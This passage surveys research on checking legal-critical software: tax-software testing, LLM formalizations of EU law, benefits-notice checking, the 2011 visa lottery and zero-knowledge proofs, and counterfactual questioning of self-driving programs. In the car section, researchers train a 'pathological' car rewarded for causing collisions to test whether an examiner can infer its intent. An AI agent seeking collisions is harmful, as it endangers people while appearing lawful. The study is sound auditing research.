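Many American taxpayers rely on tax software from private companies or volunteers, and the tax courts hold the taxpayers responsible for the software's errors. Testing this software is laborious because somebody has to work out the correct tax for every test case. An official study of programs for the 2005 tax year worked out the tax for four invented taxpayers and found that several programs never mentioned the relief available to victims of Hurricane Katrina. But four cases can't cover much of the tax code, and experts can't work out the correct tax for thousands by hand.

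Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, get around this with metamorphic testing, which compares two runs of the program instead of comparing one run with a known answer. Nobody needs to know the correct refund for a 70-year-old to know that it should be at least as large as the refund for a 60-year-old in otherwise identical circumstances, because older taxpayers get a higher standard deduction. If F(x) is the refund for taxpayer x, counted as negative when x owes money, the relation is:

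for all x and y that differ only in age, if age(x) ≥ age(y), then F(x) ≥ F(y)

They worked with tax experts to write 16 such relations from IRS publications. Some relations compare four taxpayers at once. They then built a tool, TenForty, that generates random taxpayers, changes them according to a relation, and records a failure if the two refunds violate the relation by more than a dollar. They ran it on four yearly versions of OpenTaxSolver, an open-source program whose federal calculation had about 6,000 lines in 2020. They tested each relation in ten 15-minute runs.

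The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every relation that applied to them. The 2020 version failed seven of the 16 and the 2021 version failed six. These are some of the failures, averaged over the ten runs:

| What must leave the refund unchanged | Failures in 2020 | Failures in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming the earned income credit while married and filing separately | 16,381 of 19,936 | 0 of 32,343 (rule changed) |
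| Claiming that credit as a couple above the income limit | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,556 of 16,556 |
| Claiming the education credit while married and filing separately | 15,744 of 19,596 | 15,886 of 16,989 |
| Medical expenses below 7.5% of income | 15 of 36,160 | 5,508 of 27,348 |

The earned income credit supports low earners. In 2020, married people who filed separately weren't entitled to it, but OpenTaxSolver still applied the credit if they entered a claim. In 2021 the law changed to allow such claims, so the program passed the revised test even though nobody had fixed the error.

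TenForty also sorts the passing and failing cases with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions fitted to the data, to show a programmer where to look. For medical expenses, the failures occurred when they exceeded $13,487 and the taxpayer chose to itemise deductions. The 2020 version was the first to offer that choice, and Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues suspect the update was incomplete.

If the tool finds no failure, it keeps testing variations on the same taxpayer until 90 in a row have passed. If fewer than 95% of the variations satisfied the relation, the chance of 90 passes in a row would be below 1%. This supports the relation only for taxpayers similar to that one, and a program can satisfy a relation and still calculate the wrong refund. The faulty benefit program ignores the first child, yet it would pass a test that an extra child must never lower the benefit. A program that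 gave every taxpayer the same refund would pass all 16 relations, because each requires only that one result equal another or be no worse.

Better relations would help, but they are tedious to write, especially those that compare several taxpayers. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) uses language models to derive relations from legal documents, so the quality of the tests depends on how accurately the models interpret the law.

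### Nine models reading the same law

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, measured how much such readings differ. They gave nine language models the text of ten provisions of EU law, including articles of the data protection regulation and the AI Act, and asked each model to formalize each provision as a tree. The tree has a legal consequence at the top, such as "this practice is prohibited", and its conditions underneath, joined by logical operators such as "and" and "or".

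The 90 trees form 360 pairs in which both trees cover the same provision. For each pair, a language model first identified which conditions in the two trees meant the same thing, since one tree might use three conditions where the other used two. A solver then searched for every combination of facts on which the trees reach different results. Vernie and Grabmair set aside 56 pairs that had too little in common for a useful comparison. Of the other 304, roughly half were logically equivalent and the rest disagreed on at least one case. The amount of structure two trees shared was almost unrelated to the number of cases they disagreed on, with a rank correlation of 0.09. A reviewer who finds the same concepts in two encodings therefore can't conclude that they will reach the same results.

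A model turned 148 of the disagreements into short stories to make them easier to read. In one, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits the system under four of the formalizations but not under four others. The ninth tree had no branch for this question. The split comes from an exception that mentions categorising biometric data "in the area of law enforcement". Four models treated the exception as covering any police use, while the other four also required that the data be lawfully acquired. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause, so the solver had found a real ambiguity in the law.

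Other disagreements came from errors. The model Kimi K2.5 misread a rule about who must prove that a contract term was individually negotiated, and the comparison exposed this because other models had read it correctly. But Kimi and another model, GLM-5.1, made a second mistake about the same article, which comparing those two could not reveal. The models saw only the provisions themselves, without the guidelines and related articles that a lawyer would consult, which probably increased the disagreement.

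### Checking the reasons in a benefits notice

The methods described so far all examine a program or a formalization of the law. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) examines the notice that an applicant receives. It studies CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, which must explain each decision in writing. The notice is often the only justification that the public can see.

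OpenAI's o1 language model translated the CalFresh regulations into logical rules, each labelled with its source section. It also translated the reasoning in the notice. An SMT solver then checked whether the rules, the facts of the case, the stated reason and the outcome could all be true together. If they couldn't, it returned a small set of conflicting rules, whose labels identified the sections involved.

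In one case, San Diego County ended a single man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41. The limit in the encoded case was $2,082. The solver found the notice consistent with the regulations. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the section on gross income, because an income above the limit can't justify granting benefits.

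They repeated this for 50 appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, once with the real outcome and once with the outcome reversed. The solver classified about 98% of the 100 versions correctly. It was less accurate at identifying the right sections, with scores ranging from 0.83 for citizenship to 0.51 for income, where 1 means it returned exactly the right sections. They report that its answers consistently included the expected section, so the low scores mostly reflect extra, irrelevant sections.

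The 98% comes from a very easy test. The researchers made every faulty notice by reversing an outcome, and a caseworker probably wouldn't need a solver to spot a letter that grants benefits because the applicant earns too much. Real errors are likely to be subtler. The San Diego record includes two income limits, $1,354 for ordinary applicants and $2,082 for those with a special eligibility status. The man was over both, but for someone earning $1,700 the notice would be valid under one limit and invalid under the other, and it doesn't specify which limit the county used. The study doesn't show whether the system would catch a notice that relied on the wrong limit.

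Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also caution that a failed check means the justification is wrong, but not necessarily the decision. If a county correctly refuses someone because she has too much in savings but tells her that her income is too high, the notice fails the check even though the refusal was right. The error still matters because she would prepare her appeal against the wrong reason.

### Whether code should settle what the law means

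A common objection to writing law as code is that it requires settling questions the law leaves open. Legislators sometimes choose vague words so that officials can respond to individual circumstances and courts can develop the meaning over time. Vernie and Grabmair warn that formalizing a law always involves implicit choices of interpretation, and that a formalization that looks sound may produce an unjust result in a case its author never imagined. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla concede that welfare law contains open-ended standards and discretionary judgments that logical rules can't fully capture.

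The reply is that an agency that uses software has already made these choices, and that writing the code next to the law makes them visible. Section 121 requires two years of ownership and two years of residence. To encode that requirement, Merigoux and colleagues had to decide how long a year is, and found a regulation that sets it at 365 days. They also had to decide whether the two periods must overlap, and the program makes explicit that they need not. A programmer working from a second-hand specification would have to settle the same points, perhaps without noticing. *Programming Languages and Law* adds that expressing French tax law in a new form gives people new ways to understand and debate it.

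The reply is convincing for calculations like these, but less so for a standard such as whether a contract term is "unfair", where any list of conditions will leave something out. A programmer can have an official supply the answer to such a question in each case, so that the code only works out what follows from it. Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026) take a related approach for police data in the EU in *A decision-support system applied to Law*. When their rules give contradictory answers, the system refers the conflict to a human expert.

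But that safeguard works only if somebody has encoded both sides of the conflict. Each of the eight models that split over the AI Act built one reading into its tree, so no tree alone would have produced a contradiction for an expert to resolve. Vernie and Grabmair found the ambiguity by comparing several independent versions, but an agency normally writes only one. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues also base their system's justifications on enacted law and leave out case law, partly because court decisions rarely reduce to a single agreed formula. Courts do much of the interpreting, so someone has to keep checking whether a new ruling has made the code wrong.

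## A visa lottery and proofs that keep the code secret

Each year the US diversity visa lottery offers about 50,000 immigrant visas to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States, and the State Department must distribute them in a strictly random order. A losing applicant can't tell whether the department followed this rule, because a random draw could have produced any result. Kroll and colleagues use the lottery to explain how an agency could prove that it followed a rule without publishing its code or the applicants' data.

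### The draw of 2011

The regulations prescribe three steps. Applications get numbers as they arrive, a computer puts the numbers for each world region into random order, and the department takes as many as it needs from the top of each list. The draw for the 2012 visas had almost 15 million entries. According to the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling, *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), a new program for the second step did not reorder the numbers. It took the applications in the order the computer had stored them, so 98% of the winners had applied on the first two days of a thirty-day window. The other 2% won because the system left gaps on its hard drives when applications arrived very quickly, then filled those gaps with later applications.

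Applicants noticed that nearly all the winners had applied early, and the State Department closed the results page four days after opening it. By then, about 22,000 winners had seen their results. The department declared the results void in its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011). Some of the winners sued to keep their places, but the court held that the first draw was unlawful and let stand a second draw, in which most of the plaintiffs did not win.

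The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) traces the failure to poor testing. The department had successfully used a commercial statistics program for years before managers asked a contractor to write a replacement. The contractor's tests checked the limits for each region and the total number of winners, but not whether the order was random. Counting the winners by application date would have revealed the fault before anyone saw the results.

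### Procedural regularity

Kroll and colleagues want an agency to be able to demonstrate procedural regularity, which means that it applied the same rule to everyone and did not design the rule to disadvantage anyone in particular. They derive the idea from the constitutional principle of due process. For a computer system, it has four parts:

- The agency used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
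- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls the random inputs.

Publishing the lottery's code would not prove that the draw was fair. The software appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run on the same applications would produce different winners. A corrupt official could run the program until a friend won and present that run as the only one.

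Outsiders would also need the list of applicants, and many applicants don't want it made public that they even applied. Winners may face reprisals from people who think the US government rewards its secret collaborators with visas. Replacing names with record numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the official could assign a winning number to a friend after the draw.

### Commitments and a shared seed

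The proposal relies on commitments, which are short values computed from files. The agency can publish a commitment without revealing anything about the file, but it can't later claim that it had committed to a different file.

One common construction uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. Nobody knows how to find two files that produce the same string. The agency attaches a long random value, called the opening key, to its file and publishes the hash of the two together. To open the commitment, it reveals the file and the key, and anyone can recompute the hash. If the hash didn't include the key, secrets with few possible values would be easy to guess. For example, if the file held only a number from 0 to 3, an outsider could hash all four and see which one matched.

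The agency must also make its randomness reproducible. Kroll and colleagues suggest computing all the random choices from one recorded number, the seed. Anyone with the seed can repeat the draw exactly, but whoever controls the seed also controls the result. This is a realistic danger, since an employee of the US Multi-State Lottery Association went to prison for installing software on the computer that ran the draw and using what he learned to buy winning tickets. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose mixing numbers from several sources, such as the agency, a public ceremony and the applicants.

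Suppose four people apply for one visa, and their positions on the list are Ana 0, Ben 1, Chen 2 and Dora 3. The draw would go as follows:

1. The agency publishes commitments to its program, to the ordered list and to a secret number from 0 to 3. It has chosen 3.
2. At a public ceremony, somebody draws one of four balls numbered 0 to 3. The ball is 2.
3. The program adds the two numbers and divides by four. Five divided by four leaves a remainder of 1, so Ben wins.
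4. The agency tells each applicant the decision in his or her case, with a proof that it follows from the committed program, the committed list and the two numbers.

If the ball is random, each applicant has a one-in-four chance whatever number the agency chose. The same is true if the agency chose its number at random and somebody rigged the ceremony without knowing that number. To fix the result, the agency and the person rigging the ceremony would have to collude. For millions of entries, the program would instead use the seed to compute a random-looking score for each entry and sort the entries by score.

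### How a proof can hide what it is about

The proof in the last step is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. A map puzzle shows how such a proof can work.

Suppose the agency knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match, and wants to convince a sceptic of this without revealing the colouring. It swaps the colours at random, for example by turning all the red regions blue and all the blue regions red, and publishes a commitment to the colour of each region. The sceptic picks a border, and the agency opens the commitments for the two regions on either side. They repeat this many times, with a new random swap each time.

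If the agency is lying, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with ten borders, each round has at least a 10% chance of exposing the lie. The chance that the lie goes undetected for a hundred rounds is at most 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. The sceptic learns nothing about the colouring, because each round shows her only two different colours chosen at random.

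A statement such as "this program, run on this list, selects Ben" can be translated into a very large puzzle of this kind. Practical systems use faster algebraic methods. They also derive the sceptic's choices from a hash function, so the agency can publish a single proof that anyone can check. Turing's limit on predicting what programs will do does not apply, because the proof concerns one finished run.

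### What a cheating agency could try

Suppose the agency wants Dora to win instead of Ben.

| What the agency tries | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Claims that its secret number was 1, which would make the remainder 3 | The commitment opens only to 3 |
| Repeats the draw until Dora wins | The commitment and the ceremony allow only one seed |
| Swaps Ben and Dora on the list | The commitment to the list |
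| Runs a different program that picks Dora | It can't produce a valid proof for the committed program |
| Claims to have lost an opening key, to force a new draw | The missing key is itself visible misconduct |
| Commits from the start to a program that always picks Dora | Only an inspection of the program, or a proof about what it does |
| Adds four invented applicants to the list | Nothing in these steps |

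If the key is missing, an oversight body can't tell what the agency was hiding, but Kroll and colleagues suggest that it could punish the agency and assume the worst. US courts already make similar assumptions about parties who destroy evidence.

Invented applicants are harder to deal with. If four of the eight entries are fake, the agency has a 50% chance of drawing one, and it can then give the place to anyone it likes. Ana could check that her own entry is on the committed list, but not whether the other entries belong to real people. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point to research on secure electronic voting, which has to rule out extra ballots.

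The 2011 visa lottery resembled the program that always picks Dora. The State Department could have committed to its faulty program, run it once and published a valid proof that the winners followed from it, even though 98% of them had applied in the first two days. Kroll and colleagues want an oversight body to check afterwards that the committed code implements the law, and that check would have had to find the error.

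The method also allows a stronger proof that would have exposed the error earlier. An agency can prove that its secret program has any property that a second, public program can check. Since the lottery's rule is public, the department could prove that the winners match those the rule selects for the given list and seed. A program that ignored the seed would almost certainly fail this check. But the proof helps only if someone thinks to require it, and in 2011 nobody thought to test for randomness.

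### Whether the code should be public

Kroll and colleagues challenge what they describe as the dominant view in the legal literature, that transparency will make automated decisions accountable. They argue that publishing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability.

Publishing the code is insufficient partly because readers miss errors and can't tell whether the published code made a particular decision. Some systems also update their rules after every decision, so any published version is out of date before anyone can analyse it. Publication is unnecessary because commitments and proofs can establish procedural regularity while the code stays secret. It can also do harm. Tax authorities look for signs on a return that correlate with evasion, and people who knew the signs would avoid them. A lender's formula may be a trade secret, and the data behind a decision may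 be private.

For the opposing view, Kroll and colleagues cite a 2014 article by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who call the transparency of scoring systems "essential". Citron had earlier described automated decisions as adjudication in secret, and reported concerns that programmers distort policy because they don't know enough about it. If programmers do make such mistakes, people who know the policy need to read the code, because a proof that the agency ran it consistently would not reveal them.

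The French benefits simulator supports this view. Merigoux and colleagues found its error by reading the public code, after their test cases had missed it. If the developers had published only commitments and proofs, outsiders could have confirmed that the simulator applied the same income cap to every family, but could not have discovered that the cap was wrong.

The argument for secrecy is convincing when a rule chooses whom to inspect, because the rule stops working once people know it. The argument is weak for benefits and visas, where the law already sets out the conditions and an applicant who knows them can only apply more accurately. In the visa lottery, a random draw with a fair seed gives nobody a way to improve their chances, so the department could publish the code and keep only the applicants' data secret. Kroll and colleagues don't rule this out, since they say their tools can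 be used alongside transparency.

When the code does have to stay secret, they propose that a court or oversight body could order the agency to open its commitments, perhaps confidentially. The commitments guarantee that the court sees the program that actually made the decisions. This meets part of the demand for disclosure, but it helps only if somebody has grounds to ask for an order and the court has experts who can read the code.

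### Unjust rules and false inputs

Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good. An agency could commit to a rule that refuses everyone from a poor district, apply it to every applicant and prove that it did so. Committing early makes it harder to target individuals, but a rule can still single people out by their characteristics. For example, a tax audit rule that adds weight for a particular combination of postcode, gender and month of birth might affect only a handful of taxpayers.

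Proofs about the rule itself can exclude some kinds of discrimination. For example, a lender could run its program again with the applicant's gender reversed and prove that the score stays the same. This would show that the program doesn't use gender directly, but it might still rely on something that correlates with gender. Kroll and colleagues mention length of employment, which tends to be shorter for women because some leave jobs to have children. Policymakers still have to decide which property the law requires of a program.

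These proofs don't detect false inputs. Suppose a clerk enters the income of the mother from the first section as 1,530 euros instead of 1,350. Even with the missing equals sign restored, the program would refuse her, and the agency could prove that the refusal followed from the committed rule and the committed data. The agency could open the commitment to her data for her without revealing anyone else's, and she could then discover the error. But if the agency's records are wrong about something she can't check, the proof won't reveal it.

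A proof also covers only the program's decision. People who won the lottery in May 2025 still had to get their visas. According to the National Law Review's *2027 Diversity Visa Lottery Remains on Hold After Ninth Circuit Stay* (2026), the State Department paused these visas in the winter of 2025–26, and a court did not order it to resume until 28 August 2026, about a month before that year's programme ended. Registration for the next lottery had still not opened on 2 November 2026.

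### Proofs about learned models

A learned model needs the same protections as a lottery program, but its decision rule consists of parameters, so the owner has to commit to those. *VeriLoRA* (2025), which presents a method for proving how somebody adapted a language model, groups the research by what the owner proves. A proof of inference shows that the committed model produced a particular output. A proof of training shows that the parameters came from a stated training process. Other proofs establish an overall property of the model, such as accuracy or fairness.

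*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) comes close to the scheme that Kroll and colleagues proposed. The owner commits to a model and a set of test data, adjusts the model until it meets a chosen fairness measure on that data, and proves that it does. Later checks confirm that the same model answers the vast majority of customers' requests, because an owner could otherwise get a fair model certified and use another one for its decisions.

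One such measure is statistical parity, the difference between the approval rates of two groups:

| P(approved, given group 0) − P(approved, given group 1) |

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to prove that this difference is small without running the model. It calculates an upper limit on the difference from the model's parameters and two kinds of statistics about the population: how far apart the two groups' averages are on each input, such as income, and how far anyone can be from their own group's average. The obvious alternative, running the model on many people and proving each run, is slow and shows only that the model is fair on that dataset.

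The method works because each layer of a neural network can magnify differences between its inputs only by a limited factor, which the owner can calculate from the layer's parameters. If the groups start close together and the layers don't magnify the differences much, the average outputs must also be close. The owner proves in zero knowledge that it calculated the limit correctly from the committed parameters. For a fully connected network with 47 million parameters, this took 343 seconds.

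Earlier systems handled much smaller models. Zhang and colleagues report that one scheme took several minutes to prove the fairness of a network with 130 parameters. Another would need an estimated four days (343,000 seconds) for a network with 62,000 parameters, even after reducing the number of runs to be proved from a million to 7,600. But the faster proof, unlike these, gives an upper limit on unfairness, and an examiner can't tell from a high limit whether the model is unfair or the calculation is too cautious. The result also depends on the population statistics, which might come from a census, and a lender's applicants may differ from the general population.

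The limit is also unreliable for yes-or-no decisions, because Zhang and colleagues measure statistical parity as the difference between the groups' average outputs, which in their models are scores between 0 and 1. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51. The averages differ by only 0.02, but a lender that approves scores above 0.5 would refuse the whole first group and accept the whole second. An examiner needs a proof about the final decisions, including any cut-off applied to the scores.

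Researchers have produced proofs of inference for much larger models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that a system called zkCNN took 88.3 seconds to prove one result from VGG-16, an image classifier, and that a later system, zkPyTorch, took 2.2 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a system called zkLLM on a language model, Meta's Llama-2.

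| What the proof establishes | Model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One image classification | VGG-16, 15 million parameters | 88.3 seconds (zkCNN); 2.2 seconds (zkPyTorch) |
| One full run | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388.3 seconds (zkLLM) |
| One full run on 2,048 tokens | Language model, 13 billion parameters | under 15 minutes (zkLLM) |
| One token of output | Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 150 seconds (zkPyTorch) |
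| Upper limit on the difference between groups | Neural network, 47 million parameters | 343 seconds (FairZK) |

At 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word), proving a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours. Checking a proof is much faster, taking 2.36 seconds for the Llama-2 run, so the owner does nearly all the computing.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes an alternative that needs less computation. The owner commits to every intermediate value in the run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then opens only the values along one path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. However, the proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and the owner has to reveal the parameters along the path. Revealing them to a court's expert may be acceptable, but it gives up some of the secrecy that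 zero-knowledge proofs were meant to protect.

Researchers are also trying to extend these proofs to larger models and other properties. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that its developers say can support DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, without making the proof longer or slower to check. That helps the examiner, but whether the framework is practical will depend on how long the owner takes to produce the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses proofs of training for language models.

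Such proofs are not yet a commercial product for large models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered proofs of inference, and it judges the cost for the most advanced models to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. A lender or benefits agency may need only a much smaller model, so cost is a weaker excuse for them. But they would have to prove more than the model's output. If an earlier step multiplies weekly pay by four to get monthly pay, as in the first section's example, the proof about the model would still be valid even though the decision was based on the wrong income.

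## A car crash and questions about what the car would have done

After a crash, a court often knows which traffic rule the driver broke and wants to know why. Lawyers can ask a human driver on the witness stand, but they can't question a car's program that way. Proofs like those for the visa lottery would not help much, because each covers a single finished run. Judson and colleagues built soid so that an examiner can ask what the program would have done in situations that never arose.

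Their main test case is a simulated collision at a junction. A red car has the right of way and is signalling a right turn. A blue car enters the junction anyway, the red car goes straight on, and the blue car hits it in the side. The blue car is at fault, but three explanations fit what it did:

- It relied on the turn signal, as many human drivers would.
- It rushes through junctions whatever the risk.
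- It looks for chances to cause a collision without flagrantly breaking traffic law, perhaps as part of an insurance fraud.

The law would probably treat the car's maker very differently in each case.

### The questioning loop

An examination with soid repeats the same steps for each question:

1. The examiner searches the car's logs for the decisive moment, which here is when the blue car released its brakes. The log records the program's inputs at that moment, such as the red car's position (1.376 on one axis) and its signal (right).
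2. She chooses a query. A factual query keeps every logged value, while a counterfactual query replaces some of them with other values or ranges. In both cases she also names a behaviour, such as moving.
3. soid runs the program symbolically on those inputs and obtains a formula for the paths it can take.
4. An SMT solver answers the query with a proof or a concrete scenario.
5. She adds the answer to a list of established facts, then asks another question or stops.

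She uses the answers to guide the examination. If a different turn signal would have kept the blue car waiting, for example, she can skip asking whether it was trying to lure the red car into a crash.

She first asks a factual question, whether, given the logged inputs, the program decided to move. She needs to check this because a car can also roll into a junction if its brakes have failed.

The examiner needs to know what the inputs and outputs mean, but she doesn't have to read any code. A web interface lets her choose the moment with a slider and pick the changes from menus. The tool needs white-box access, so the car's maker has to hand over the program, including any learned model.

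Two restrictions keep the questions manageable. The examiner can change the situation only from the chosen moment onwards, although she may put the red car somewhere it could not have reached. The surroundings then stay frozen while the program decides, so soid doesn't need a model of how other drivers behave. The answers can therefore show what the blue car would have tried to do, but not whether the cars would still have collided, because that also depends on the red car.

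### "Would", "might" and the real event

A counterfactual query covers a family of scenarios, such as every case in which the red car's signal may differ and everything else stays as logged. Let φ stand for the conditions that define the family, F for the real event, Π for the program's logic and β for the behaviour in question. The two kinds of query are then:

**would:** (φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β is true for all values

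**might:** φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ β is true for at least one set of values

The symbols ∧, ¬ and → mean "and", "not" and "if … then". (Judson and colleagues write the second formula in a longer but equivalent form.) As with the benefit program, the solver answers a "would" query by searching for an exception, and it shows the examiner any it finds.

The term ¬F excludes the real event, which could otherwise determine the answer by itself. Without ¬F, the answer to whether the blue car might have moved under some signal would always be yes, and the answer to whether it would have stayed put under every signal would always be no, because the car did move. The program represents the signal as one of three settings, so excluding the real one leaves two to check.

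Excluding the logged scenario has less effect when an input can take many values. If the red car's position can be anything from 1.0 to 1.5, ¬F excludes the logged scenario at 1.376 but keeps one at 1.3761, which is practically the same event. A "might" query about moving could then return yes without giving the examiner any new information. She can avoid this by excluding a wider band around the real position.

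She also has to make sure that the family of scenarios isn't empty. If she leaves every input as logged and then removes the real event, no scenarios remain, so no exception can exist. The solver will then confirm both that the car would have moved and that it would have stayed put. A "might" query on the same family reveals the mistake, because the answer is no for both behaviours.

### Three cars at one junction

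To test whether such questions can tell the three explanations apart, Judson and colleagues trained a car to fit each one. The cars had the same C code but different learned models. The researchers trained each model with different rewards, using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring.

The "standard" car gained points for speed and lost many for crashing. It lost no points for moving without the right of way if doing so was safe. The "impatient" car earned 2,000 points for finishing and lost none for a collision. The "pathological" car earned 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing.

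All three cars enter the junction and crash. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues mention a fourth learned model in *soid*, their paper named after the tool. This "defensive" model doesn't crash in this scenario.

These are the answers for the three cars that crashed:

| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Time per car | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it decide to move? | yes | yes | yes | about 4 s | 1 |
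| Would it have moved whatever the red car's signal? | no | yes | yes | about 8 s | 3 |
| Would it have moved whatever the red car's signal and wherever it was between 1.0 and 1.5? | no | yes | no | 166–220 s | 19 |

The standard car would have waited under at least one other setting of the red car's turn signal, which fits the explanation that it relied on that signal. The other two cars would have moved whatever the signal showed.

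The position question then distinguishes the impatient car, which moves in every scenario, from the pathological car, which sometimes waits. When the pathological car waits, the red car must be somewhere other than its logged position, because the answer to the signal question already showed that the pathological car always moves when the red car is there. The standard car's second "no" adds no information, since the larger family of scenarios still contains the exception from the smaller one.

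Each car therefore has its own pair of answers, but a car with the pathological pair isn't necessarily trying to cause collisions. A careful car that can't read turn signals would give exactly the same answers. It enters a junction if the other car is far enough away and otherwise waits. At the logged position, it would move whatever the signal, and at some other positions it would wait.

Judson and colleagues could identify the pathological car from its answers because they had trained all three cars and knew the candidates. An examiner with an unfamiliar car would have to ask something narrower. In introducing the case, Judson and colleagues suggest asking whether the blue car would have waited if it had arrived first and the red car wasn't signalling a turn. The careful car would drive on through the empty junction, whereas a car looking for a collision might wait for the red car to enter.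 The query in the table is broader. Its answer of "no" comes with a concrete scenario, which the examiner should look at before drawing any conclusion about the car's purpose.

### What the answers cost

The log fixed nearly all the inputs, so the solver had to consider only three paths for the signal question. Fixing the inputs largely avoids the explosion of paths that makes symbolic execution impractical for large programs.

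Letting the position vary led to about six times as many paths and took 20 to 30 times as long, with most of the extra time going to symbolic execution. A real car's program takes many such numbers, including speeds, distances and angles, and an examiner may want to vary several at once. The experiment doesn't show how long that would take.

Adding a third car outside the junction created no new paths, because that car didn't affect the decision. But the formulas became longer, and the signal question took about 17 seconds instead of 8.

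Judson and colleagues also asked both counterfactual questions in the opposite form, such as whether the car might ever *not* have moved instead of whether it would always have moved. A "yes" to one form means a "no" to the other, so the answers had to be consistent, and they were. The researchers conclude that the two forms take nearly identical time. That holds for the signal question, but the position question took 166 seconds in one form and 280 in the other for the pathological car, and 220 and 139 seconds respectively for the impatient car.

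### A correct model with the wrong units

In a second experiment, the error was outside the learned model. Judson and colleagues trained a decision tree on a standard medical dataset to classify people as at high or low risk of diabetes. One of its inputs is body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The surrounding program calculates BMI from weight and height, but it receives them in pounds and inches and doesn't convert them.

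A person who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall (113.4 kilograms and 1.778 metres) has a BMI of about 36, which counts as obese. But the program divides 250 by 70 squared and gets 0.05. The tree then correctly applies its rules to a BMI that no living person could have.

Because soid analyzes the whole program, its results reflect the missing conversion. Judson and colleagues first confirmed that the program had classified an applicant with a logged weight of 249.973 as low risk. They then asked whether any weight would have led to a high-risk classification. The solver took about four seconds to determine that one would.

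They conclude that the weight affected the classification and that the missing conversion contributed to the error. The first conclusion follows from the answers, but the second needs more evidence. A correct program would also classify most low-risk people as high risk at a large enough weight, so the "yes" alone doesn't show a fault.

The weight in the solver's scenario could reveal the error. If the tree's cut-off were a BMI of 30, the faulty program would reach it for a person 70 inches tall only at a weight of 147,000 pounds. An examiner seeing that number would immediately suspect the units. She could also restrict the query to realistic weights and ask whether every weight from 100 to 700 pounds would have led to the same classification. The answer would be yes, although weight should matter a great deal, because the faulty program's BMI stays below 0.15 over that whole range.

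### Intention as a pattern of behaviour

The three-car experiment assumes that it makes sense to ask about a car's purpose. The aircraft agent in the second section stored its intentions as data that an examiner could look up, but the cars trained by Q-learning have no such record.

Judson and colleagues justify the question by pointing out that the law often punishes the same harm more severely if somebody caused it on purpose. They cite the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who said that even a dog can tell being kicked from being stumbled over.

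The functional notion of intention used here depends on what the car does rather than on what happens inside it. This leaves open whether a program can have intentions. Courts can't replay a human driver's thoughts either, so they infer purpose from how the person acted. By the same standard, an examiner can find that a car acted consistently with a purpose of causing collisions, however its program reached the decision.

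The same kind of question could help divide responsibility between machines. Judson and colleagues imagine a pedestrian crossing against the signal, hidden from an approaching car by a truck. A system that manages the junction misidentifies the pedestrian as a cyclist and warns the car about a cyclist. The car later recognises the pedestrian but can't stop in time.

The examiner would ask whether the warning made the car brake, and whether a correct one would have made it brake harder. If the answer to both is yes, that suggests the car relied on the warning and braked enough to avoid a faster-moving cyclist, so much of the blame belongs to the system at the junction. If the answer to both is no, that suggests the warning hardly mattered and the car is the only machine to blame.

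A finding about a car's functional intention doesn't settle who should be punished. When a human driver crashes on purpose, the person who intended the crash is also responsible for it, but a car's maker may have wanted a safe car and, because of a software fault, released one that seeks collisions. Judson and colleagues suggest that the maker should answer for its car much as a business answers for employees it failed to train. They leave open how a court should weigh the car's apparent intent against documents showing that the maker intended something else.

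The maker's training records may be better evidence of what the maker wanted. Anyone who read the pathological car's reward function would see that it awards 500 points for a collision. But the reward function alone doesn't establish how the finished car behaves, so an examiner would want evidence of both the maker's intent and the car's behavior.

Judson and colleagues note that an emergency might justify driving like the impatient car, if entering the junction more slowly would cause more harm than a minor crash. They therefore use soid only to supply the facts and leave the final judgment to a person.

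### Measuring how far a car acted towards a collision

soid answers questions about single decisions, with the surroundings held still. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, developed a companion method for a whole sequence of decisions whose results are partly a matter of chance. It asks how much the car could influence the outcome and how close it came to doing whatever would make that outcome most likely.

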